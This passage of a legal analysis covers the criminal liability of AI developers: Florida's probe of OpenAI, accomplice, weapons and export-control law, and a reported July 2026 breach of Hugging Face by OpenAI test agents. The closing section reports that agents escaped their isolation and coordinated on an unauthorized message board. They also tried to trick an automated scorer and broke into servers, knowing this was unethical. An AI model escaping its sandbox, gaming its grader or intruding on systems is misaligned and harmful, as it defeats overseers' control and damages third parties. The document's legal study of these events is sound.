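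Ramsden and Loring think the state is looking for evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk, made design choices despite it and told the public something different. They compare it to evidence from a New Mexico civil case, where a jury found the social media company Meta liable over harm to children. Such evidence would be useful in a consumer-protection case or for a charge based on recklessness. It would be less useful for proving that OpenAI was an accomplice, because a policy of seldom reporting threats to the police may be careless but does not show that anyone at the company wanted a shooting.

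No charge against OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. In October, Ikner's lawyers asked for the evidence the state had gathered in its investigation of the company, including anything that might help him contest his guilt or get a lighter sentence.

### The state's civil suit and the proposed law

Florida filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The complaint alleges unfair and deceptive trade practices, including falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state wants damages and an end to those practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state does not need to prove that OpenAI intended to help a killer.

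In late September the state asked the court in that case for an injunction barring OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge could grant the injunction without deciding whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

On September 8, Uthmeier also proposed new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). The proposal suggests that he sees a gap in existing law, or at least a serious risk of losing under it. It does not prove that the gap exists, because legislatures often pass new laws to remove doubt or increase penalties. Courts would give the proposal little weight in deciding what the principals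 statute means. The new offense could not apply to the 2025 shooting because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted.

### OpenAI's defense

When Florida announced its investigation, an OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company was responsible for the shooting (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says that after learning of the attack, it found an account it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police.

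OpenAI has set out its defense more fully in the civil suits that victims and their families have brought in federal court in Florida. In one motion it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended claims, arguing that established law does not recognize them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No ruling on that motion had become public by early December.

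In a criminal case, the argument that OpenAI did not know about the plan would matter more than the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product, which affects only the claims that it was defective. If OpenAI did not know, prosecutors could not show that it meant to help. A lawyer for one victim's family claims that OpenAI had identified the suspect as a potential risk but failed to alert the authorities, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors*. Proof of that claim would weaken OpenAI's position considerably, although OpenAI could have known that the suspect was dangerous without wanting him to attack.

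### Accomplice liability under federal law

The federal accomplice statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, also punishes a helper as if he had committed the crime. In Rosemond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court explained what prosecutors must prove. Justus Rosemond and two others went to a Utah park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired a handgun. Prosecutors were not sure who had fired, so they argued that Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug crime either as the shooter or as an accomplice.

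The Court held that an accomplice must act to further the crime and intend to help bring it about. The act can be small and need not contribute to every part of the crime, but the intent must cover the whole offense. Rosemond therefore had to know about the gun early enough to have a real chance to walk away. The Court sent the case back because the jury instructions had not made this clear.

Under *Rosemond*, a jury can find that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it intends that crime. This helps prosecutors, but the Court expressly left open whether the same is true of someone who only incidentally makes a crime easier, such as a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". An AI developer that sells access to a known attacker could be in much the same position.

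An older case suggests that what the company sells makes a difference. In Direct Sales Co. v. United States (1943), a mail-order drug company had sold a small-town doctor in South Carolina far more morphine than his practice could have needed, even though the government had warned it that illegal suppliers were using it as a source. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy because the jury could infer from the quantities and its sales methods that it had joined in the doctor's illegal business. The Court distinguished morphine from ordinary goods, such as the sugar bootleggers had bought in an earlier case, because a seller of a dangerous and restricted drug has more reason to suspect misuse.

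A general-purpose AI model is like sugar in that most buyers use it lawfully and no law restricts who may buy it. But a developer would have more trouble claiming to sell an ordinary product if its own tests had found a severe cyber danger.

### What the civil cases add

Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies knew that the group used their services to recruit and raise money but did not do enough to remove it.

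The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, their recommendation software treated its videos like any other content, and the family had not linked the services to this particular attack. Failing to remove the group did not make the companies liable, because they had no legal duty to do so. However, the Court said that a company might be liable if, for instance, it provided routine services in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group especially dangerous goods, and it cited Direct Sales as a comparison.

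In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), Mexico sued US gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers had taken across the border. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminals' use of their products, but it has an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done so by aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. It said the manufacturers kept supplying those dealers, refused to control their distributors and made guns that appealed to the cartels, including a pistol with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

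The Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. Mexico's complaint did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with, or show that they treated the suspect dealers differently from others. Indifference to what happens to a product is not enough to make its manufacturer an accomplice. The Court also noted that many law-abiding people might want the guns that Mexico complained about.

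Neither decision controls a criminal case against an AI developer. Taamneh interpreted a civil statute that requires knowledge, whereas a prosecutor generally has to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Facts too weak for that kind of civil suit will usually be too weak for a conviction, but a plaintiff's victory would not show that a prosecutor could win. Smith & Wesson is a better guide because the Court used the ordinary federal rules on criminal accomplices, including Rosemond. But both cases ended at the complaint stage, and a criminal investigation can uncover internal messages that the plaintiffs never saw. Florida's courts also have the final say on what Florida's principals statute means.

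Some states have a lesser offense that does not require the helper to want the crime to happen. In New York, a person can be guilty of criminal facilitation for providing the means to commit a felony while believing it probable that the recipient intends to commit a crime. The recipient must then use that help to commit the felony. Prosecutors could charge this offense if a developer knew about an attacker but was indifferent to the result.

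### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions show how much such cases depend on evidence of intent. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage.com, a classified-ads website, and charged seven people who had created or managed it. The main charges were under the Travel Act, which covers people who facilitate certain crimes, including prostitution, and requires intent similar to an accomplice's.

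According to the indictment, Backpage's employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, and coached advertisers on wording that would pass the site's moderation. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified for the government. In November 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of facilitating prostitution. It convicted a co-founder, Michael Lacey, of only one money-laundering count and acquitted two lower-level managers of all charges. Helping to run a company with a criminal business was therefore not enough for a conviction.

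The FedEx case went differently. Prosecutors indicted the company in 2014 for conspiring with online pharmacies that supplied drugs without valid prescriptions. They alleged that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the FDA and members of Congress had warned FedEx about the trade, and that the company kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning their operators had been arrested or convicted. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

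FedEx went to trial in 2016 before a judge, without a jury. The judge had doubted whether prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. He also asked to hear from two DEA agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx but never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies altogether. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the charges without explanation. That decision sets no precedent, and the lack of a clear instruction from the DEA may have mattered as much as any rule of law.

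Just Security identifies three features of the conduct that help explain the different results. These features are useful signs of intent, but no statute makes them a test.

| | Backpage | FedEx | The hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Employees rewrote illegal ads and coached advertisers | Drivers delivered packages as usual | The model can help plan a particular attack, but no employee chooses to help that attacker |
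| Did it mainly serve criminals? | Much of the help was useful only for selling sex | Online pharmacies were a small part of its business | Most users have lawful purposes |
| Was the business shaped around them? | It pursued prostitution ads after Craigslist left the market | It built an ordinary delivery service | It wants to match its competitors |

The second and third factors clearly favor the developer. It sells a general-purpose model and has no plan to attract hackers. Its safeguards are weak because it is in a hurry, not because it wants criminals to get around them. A prosecutor could prove that the company expected some misuse, but the gun manufacturers also expected misuse, and FedEx had received direct warnings.

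The first factor is harder to apply to AI. A delivery driver gives every customer much the same service, whereas a model might find a weakness in one hospital's network and write the code to exploit it. The attacker then receives more specific help than Backpage gave its advertisers. But specific help usually proves intent because a person decided to give it. Backpage's employees had read the ads they rewrote and knew what the ads were for, but an AI developer's employees may never see the attacker's conversation. The model's detailed answers could help show that the developer contributed to the crime, but they are weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

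A charge of aiding a cyberattack would therefore probably fail on Bullock and Arnold's facts. The false statement about the tests does not change this much, because concealing a danger from the public might help the company sell its model but does not show that the company wanted anyone to use the model for a crime.

### When the company knows who the attacker is

The case becomes stronger if the developer learns about a particular attacker. Suppose its monitoring system flags an account using the model against hospital networks, and a company investigator confirms that it belongs to a ransomware gang. If the developer closes the account, it has stopped helping. The gang might open another, but the developer would have a good argument that it never intended to assist them.

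The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, involve a similar decision. OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people. The plaintiffs in 41 suits allege that two employees had found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, and in November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the suits.

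These are civil claims that OpenAI failed to warn people. Accomplice liability generally requires an act, and failing to tell the police counts only if the defendant had a legal duty to speak. OpenAI denies that it had this duty. Even if the plaintiffs can prove that employees recognized the threat, OpenAI closed the shooter's account, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to help the shooter.

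If the hypothetical developer instead leaves the gang's account open, it does more than stay silent, because each new session gives the gang help that the company knows the gang will probably use for a crime. The developer would cite FedEx and Taamneh and argue that it treated the gang like any other customer. The prosecutor would reply that the tech companies in Taamneh had no connection to a particular attack, while this developer knew which networks the gang was targeting. The question that Rosemond left open about the gun-store owner would then matter a great deal. A federal charge is possible, but a judge might dismiss it if the evidence showed only indifference.

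If no one had read the investigator's report when another department renewed the gang's subscription, prosecutors might also be unable to find one person who both understood the attacks and chose to keep helping. Prosecutors could use willful blindness to prove that an executive knew about the attacks, but not that he intended to help with them.

The charge would be much more plausible if employees gave the gang special treatment. A manager might exempt the gang from monitoring because it pays well, or an engineer might rewrite the gang's prompts after the safeguards block them. Like Backpage's editors, these employees would be removing obstacles to a crime they knew about. A jury could infer that they wanted the attacks to succeed so that the payments would continue, even if they would have preferred the gang to make its money some other way. The company could also be guilty under respondeat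 superior.

A company that builds its whole business around attackers runs the greatest risk of prosecution. Ruslans Bondars ran Scan4You, a service that told hackers whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. Legitimate services also scan suspicious files, but they share the results with antivirus companies, and Scan4You promised not to. In 2018 a federal jury convicted Bondars of offenses including aiding computer intrusions, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. An AI company that removed its model's safeguards and advertised it to ransomware gangs would risk a similar prosecution.

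General warnings are much weaker evidence than any of these facts. In December 2026, 21 US prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to adopt safeguards against gun violence, including human review of high-risk conversations and referral of serious threats to the police (WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*). A company that ignored the letter would find it harder to claim it had never considered the problem, but the letter does not identify a user who is about to commit a crime. A few federal weapons laws require less than intent to help, so the answer may differ for a model that assists with the weapons they cover.

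### Free speech and Section 230

OpenAI's argument about factual information raises a First Amendment question. The amendment protects the publication of many facts that criminals can use, but not speech that deliberately assists a crime. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a murderer had followed a book of instructions for contract killers. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it had intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding the murders. A publisher without that intent would have a much stronger defense, so the First Amendment question may depend on the same evidence as accomplice liability.

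Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

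Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It clearly covers a website that hosts a user's post, but it may not cover ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI's own model composes them. Higher courts have not yet settled the question.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, but it overrides state laws that conflict with it, including criminal ones. In 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss pimping charges against Backpage's executives, less than two years before the federal indictment. If courts decided that Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers, Florida could lose its case against OpenAI even with good evidence of intent, but a federal prosecutor could still bring charges on the same facts.

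## Weapons and export-control statutes: models their own developers rate as dangerous

AI developers now publish findings much like the one the hypothetical developer hid. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had some of them lifted. In the system card's discussion of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the company's GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. OpenAI released the model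 broadly two days later, and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections.

These documents are good evidence that each company knew what its model could do, but most weapons charges require knowledge of what a particular person plans to do. A pharmacist can know that a medicine can kill without knowing that the next customer plans to poison someone. In its launch post, Anthropic also said it expected adversaries, including people who could profit from cyberattacks, to try to get around its safeguards, but this was a prediction about a group, made to explain why it had built stronger safeguards.

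Ordinary accomplice liability requires that the helper want the crime to happen, but under three federal statutes on weapons and terrorism, knowledge can be enough.

| | Biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175) | Weapons instruction (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Material support for terrorism (18 U.S.C. 2339A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help covered | Assisting a foreign state or an organization to develop, acquire or keep a biological weapon | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Providing property or services for use in any of a long list of serious crimes |
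| Mental state | "knowingly assists" | Intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence, or "knowing that such person intends to use" it for one | "knowing or intending that they are to be used" in a listed crime |
| Maximum prison term | Life | 20 years | 15 years, or life if someone dies |

### Knowing what a user intends

Section 175 (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013) mainly punishes people who make or possess such weapons. Software is not a biological agent, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the words "knowingly assists", which cover help to a foreign state or "any organization". Federal law defines an organization as a person other than an individual, so if a model helped someone working alone, the prosecutor would probably have to use ordinary accomplice law and prove intent.

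A prosecutor might argue that "knowingly" applies only to the assistance. A developer that knew it was serving a customer would then be guilty if the customer turned out to be making a weapon. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Flores-Figueroa v. United States (2009). It held that a ban on "knowingly" using another person's identification required proof that the defendant knew the identification belonged to someone else. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to know that the customer was working on a weapon.

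The law also exempts peaceful purposes, including genuine research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains. Anthropic planned to give selected life scientists a version of Fable 5 without its biology safeguards. Helping them with legitimate research would not violate section 175, even though other people could use some of the same knowledge to cause harm.

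Section 842(p) fits a chatbot's answers more naturally because it concerns information. Congress passed it in 1999, after asking the Department of Justice to study public instructions for making such weapons and how far the First Amendment protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a prosecutor must prove that the defendant either intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knew that the recipient intended to use it that way. An abridged version of *Bomb-Making Online* adds that the ban probably covers distribution over the internet.

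A general release meets neither condition. Nobody at the hypothetical developer wants an attack, and the words "such person" require knowledge about a particular recipient. Even if the company is sure that a few of its millions of users are dangerous, it doesn't know which ones.

Intent can be hard to prove even against a speaker who sympathizes with the crime. Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had been to prison for arson, told an audience in San Diego in 2003 how he had made a firebomb. Prosecutors charged him under section 842(p), and the jury deadlocked in 2007. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day.

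These two statutes don't cover cyberattacks, the danger in Bullock and Arnold's example, but Section 2339A can. Its list of crimes includes intentionally damaging computers in a way that disrupts medical treatment or threatens public safety, and prosecutors do not have to prove a political motive. Access to a model is probably a "service", which the statute counts as material support.

Section 2339A could therefore apply if the hypothetical developer discovered a ransomware gang among its customers. If a manager renewed the gang's subscription knowing that it would use the model to shut down a hospital, indifference to the result might not be a defense. That makes this charge easier to prove than accomplice liability, at least in theory. For the general release, the prosecutor would still need to show that somebody at the company knew its service was "to be used" in such a crime, and the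 evaluation shows only that it could be.

A neighboring statute, section 2339B, is stricter about customers who belong to a State Department-designated foreign terrorist organization, because the company only has to know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the statute's ban on supporting such groups, even for people who wanted to teach them to resolve disputes peacefully. A developer that identifies such a group's account should close it even if the group only wants help with translations.

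### Bond and the ordinary meaning of a weapon

A court might hesitate to treat a software subscription as support for terrorism even if the statute's text covers it. The best precedent for that caution is Bond v. United States (2014). Carol Anne Bond learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband and spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the international chemical weapons treaty, and that law defines a chemical weapon to include almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm.

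The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Bond. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the law did not cover her conduct. He reasoned that no ordinary speaker would call it chemical warfare and that states already prosecute such assaults. Without a clear statement from Congress, the Court would not read a law about weapons of war as a federal law against poisoning. The other three justices thought the text did cover her conduct but ruled for her on constitutional grounds.

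A developer could cite *Bond* against a prosecutor who treats every harmful chatbot answer as a weapons offense, for instance after a user poisons a neighbor. *Bond* would help less after a biological attack or a cyberattack that closed hospitals in several states, because the Court was protecting the states' authority over local crime and distinguished the defendant's revenge from crimes such as terrorism that could cause mass suffering. *Bond* doesn't add a mental-state requirement to a statute. In a disaster case, the developer's better defense would usually be that it did not know what the attacker intended.

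### When access to a model is an export

Export-control law can apply before anyone plans an attack. The State Department controls military items and the technical data needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both departments treat information as something a company can export. Under Commerce's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

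On June 12, 2026, Commerce applied these rules to Anthropic, ordering it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. The law firm alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls Commerce's action unprecedented.

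Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rule. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

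Export controls are hard to apply to a model used online because the customer receives only its answers, while the weights (the numbers that make the model work) stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls and doubts that remote use is an export. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, which has not become law, to extend the controls to remote access. The vote suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

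Commerce could reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also reply, as Rozenshtein discusses, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That theory would better justify restricting answers that give weapon designs than banning all use, and Commerce's letter named the models, not particular answers.

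On June 26 Commerce let named organizations use Mythos 5, saying that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It then withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A legal-technology company had sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026), but the withdrawal makes a court ruling on whether the order was legal unlikely.

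The Biden Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The replacement took effect on November 19, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). It restricts advanced chips and the use of large amounts of computing power by companies based in China and certain other countries, but it does not require a license whenever a foreign customer uses an American chatbot.

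### Knowledge, willfulness and the Roth case

Some export restrictions depend on what the exporter knows about the customer's plans. Commerce defines knowledge more broadly than criminal law usually does, to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. It can infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded the facts or avoided learning them. Under the November rule, Commerce will presume that a chip exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data center won't supply enough information to rule one out.

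A separate rule restricts Americans' support for foreign weapons programs, even when they export nothing controlled. For example, they need a license to perform a service that they know "may assist or benefit" a foreign biological weapons program. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that the rule could apply to helping a customer train an AI model for such a program. The word "may" makes the rule broader than the three weapons statutes. A developer could be at risk if its investigators thought an account very probably belonged to a foreign biological weapons program, even if they weren't certain.

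However, a developer can rate a model as dangerous without knowing of any such customer. Anthropic also reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries. That report shows more knowledge of actual users than a danger rating does, but training a competing model is not a weapons program.

Breaking these rules is a crime only if the violation is willful, in which case an individual can face up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness.

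United States v. Roth (2011) shows what willfulness means in practice, though the case arose under the State Department's controls. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma to control the flight of drones. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to technical data from the project. He also took project data to China after the university's export-control officer had warned him that the law restricted it. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

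On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled military items. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and upheld his convictions. Prosecutors had to show that he knew exporting the data was unlawful, but not that he knew which entry on the list covered it.

The closest AI equivalent would be an executive who receives a letter from Commerce restricting a model's weights, hears from the company's export lawyer that foreign employees may not have them, and gives them access anyway. The letter and the lawyer's advice would be evidence that the executive knew the conduct was illegal, as the officer's warning was for Roth. Anthropic, by contrast, complied with Commerce's order within hours. Without such a letter, a developer that let foreign customers use its model online could point to Commerce's own advisory opinions, and a prosecutor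 would struggle to prove that the developer knew it was breaking the law. Proving that the developer knew its test result was false would not be enough, because that would not show it knew the export needed a license.

### Restricted access, open access and published weights

A developer with a dangerous model can choose how widely to release it, and that choice affects what the developer will later know about the model's users.

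| | Restricted access | General access with weak safeguards | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mythos 5 | The hypothetical developer's model | The same model, free for anyone to download |
| What the developer knows about users | Who they are and why they want access | Little at first, more if it monitors their use | Almost nothing |
| Can it cut off a user? | Yes | Yes, if it notices the misuse | No |
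| Commerce's export rules | Cover the weights; online use is disputed | Cover the weights; online use is disputed | Probably don't apply once the weights are public |

Restricted access is the safest of the three in most respects, but it gives the developer the most information about each customer. If a vetting team writes that it suspects an applicant is a front for a weapons program and the sales department approves the applicant anyway, prosecutors have a named customer and evidence that the company was warned. A company that checked its customers honestly and was fooled would have a good defense.

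When a model is generally available, weak safeguards make misuse more likely, but the developer may not know who is responsible unless it monitors use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks. A prosecutor could use the same records to show what the company's investigators saw and how quickly they acted. A developer that monitors nobody faces less legal risk under the weapons statutes, although switching off monitoring for a suspicious account could amount to willful blindness.

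Publishing the weights may be the most dangerous choice, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back, but it may carry the least risk under these laws. Commerce's regulations generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain and share without restriction, and even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. Sending the weights privately to one foreign company could therefore require a license, while posting them publicly would not. No one has tested whether a developer could escape an "is informed" letter by posting the weights, and doing so after receiving one would look very much like an attempt to evade the order.

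The weapons statutes would still apply if the developer published the weights to help a terrorist group, or perhaps if it knew that a particular group was waiting to use them in an attack. A state could also bring a reckless homicide charge after a death, since that crime does not require the developer to have known who the attacker was.

Congress could close the gap in the export rules, but developers might then argue that publishing weights is free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring him to get a license to publish an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that source code was speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They acknowledge that the law on software is unsettled, and think agencies would need new legislation to require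 approval for model releases.

### Whether candid reports increase legal risk

A frank safety report would generally give prosecutors little help under the weapons statutes, because a report about the model's abilities does not show what any user intended. A company's lawyers would have more reason to worry about the report supporting a reckless homicide charge, where awareness of the danger is an element of the crime, or a fraud charge if the company said something different in public.

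The Anthropic episode also shows that candor can harm a developer even without a prosecution. Mayer Brown observes that the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a national security risk. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. A developer could conclude that publishing less is safer.

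OpenAI did not draw that conclusion and announced on August 7, less than two months after the order, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency as the reason. OpenAI may also have expected the government to learn of the results anyway, so its example does not prove that other companies will be equally open.

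A company's records of a danger can also show what it did about it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it, the US and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. It had said at launch that British government testers had made progress toward such a method and that perfect protection was probably impossible. These records would help the defense if a jury had to decide whether Anthropic consciously disregarded a risk. They would help less if the company had ignored a specific warning, which is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities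 that other public models could also find.

The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about discouraging safety reviews in Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises (1992). An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety meetings, and the company said that handing them over would deter frank discussion. The court ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to review their safety, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. That reasoning applies less well to an AI developer under pressure to release a model quickly, because the harm may come years later and be hard to trace to the model. But a developer that stops testing gives up its best evidence of care, and an internal message saying that it stopped to avoid creating a record would probably hurt it more than a bad test result.

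## Computer crime by a developer's own agents: the Hugging Face breach

Testing a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser. A person who did what these agents did would probably have committed several crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against computer intrusion. No court has decided whether a company commits those crimes when its software breaks in without being told to.

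### The breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to show their full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got past the isolation controls on July 8 and later found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

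Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The investigators found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway.

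Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating an alert about unusual activity in its systems, and on July 20 its staff found that OpenAI's agents had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

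Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Meta made a similar disclosure in August, as Slabe notes, so other developers face the same legal question.

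### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's criminal exposure depends on what its staff knew before July 11, and they had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on an internal service. Some agents had reached the internet by May 26, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet use. Agents also used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials that month, in one case to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the credential use to the July attack, but a prosecutor would want to know whether anyone noticed it at the time.

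On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after the internal service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions over the next day. Testing resumed on July 7, the day before agents reached the internet again.

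OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications at that point. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that the models were breaking out of their test environments.

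The independent investigation does not settle what staff knew. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine the earlier training incidents or how OpenAI investigated the breach. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but to prove an employee's mens rea, a prosecutor would need the messages and testimony of the people who handled the earlier warnings.

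### What the CFAA requires

Four CFAA offenses come closest to covering the breach. Each requires a mental state for the defendant's act, and two also require one for the harm.

| | The act | The harm | Maximum prison term for a first offense |
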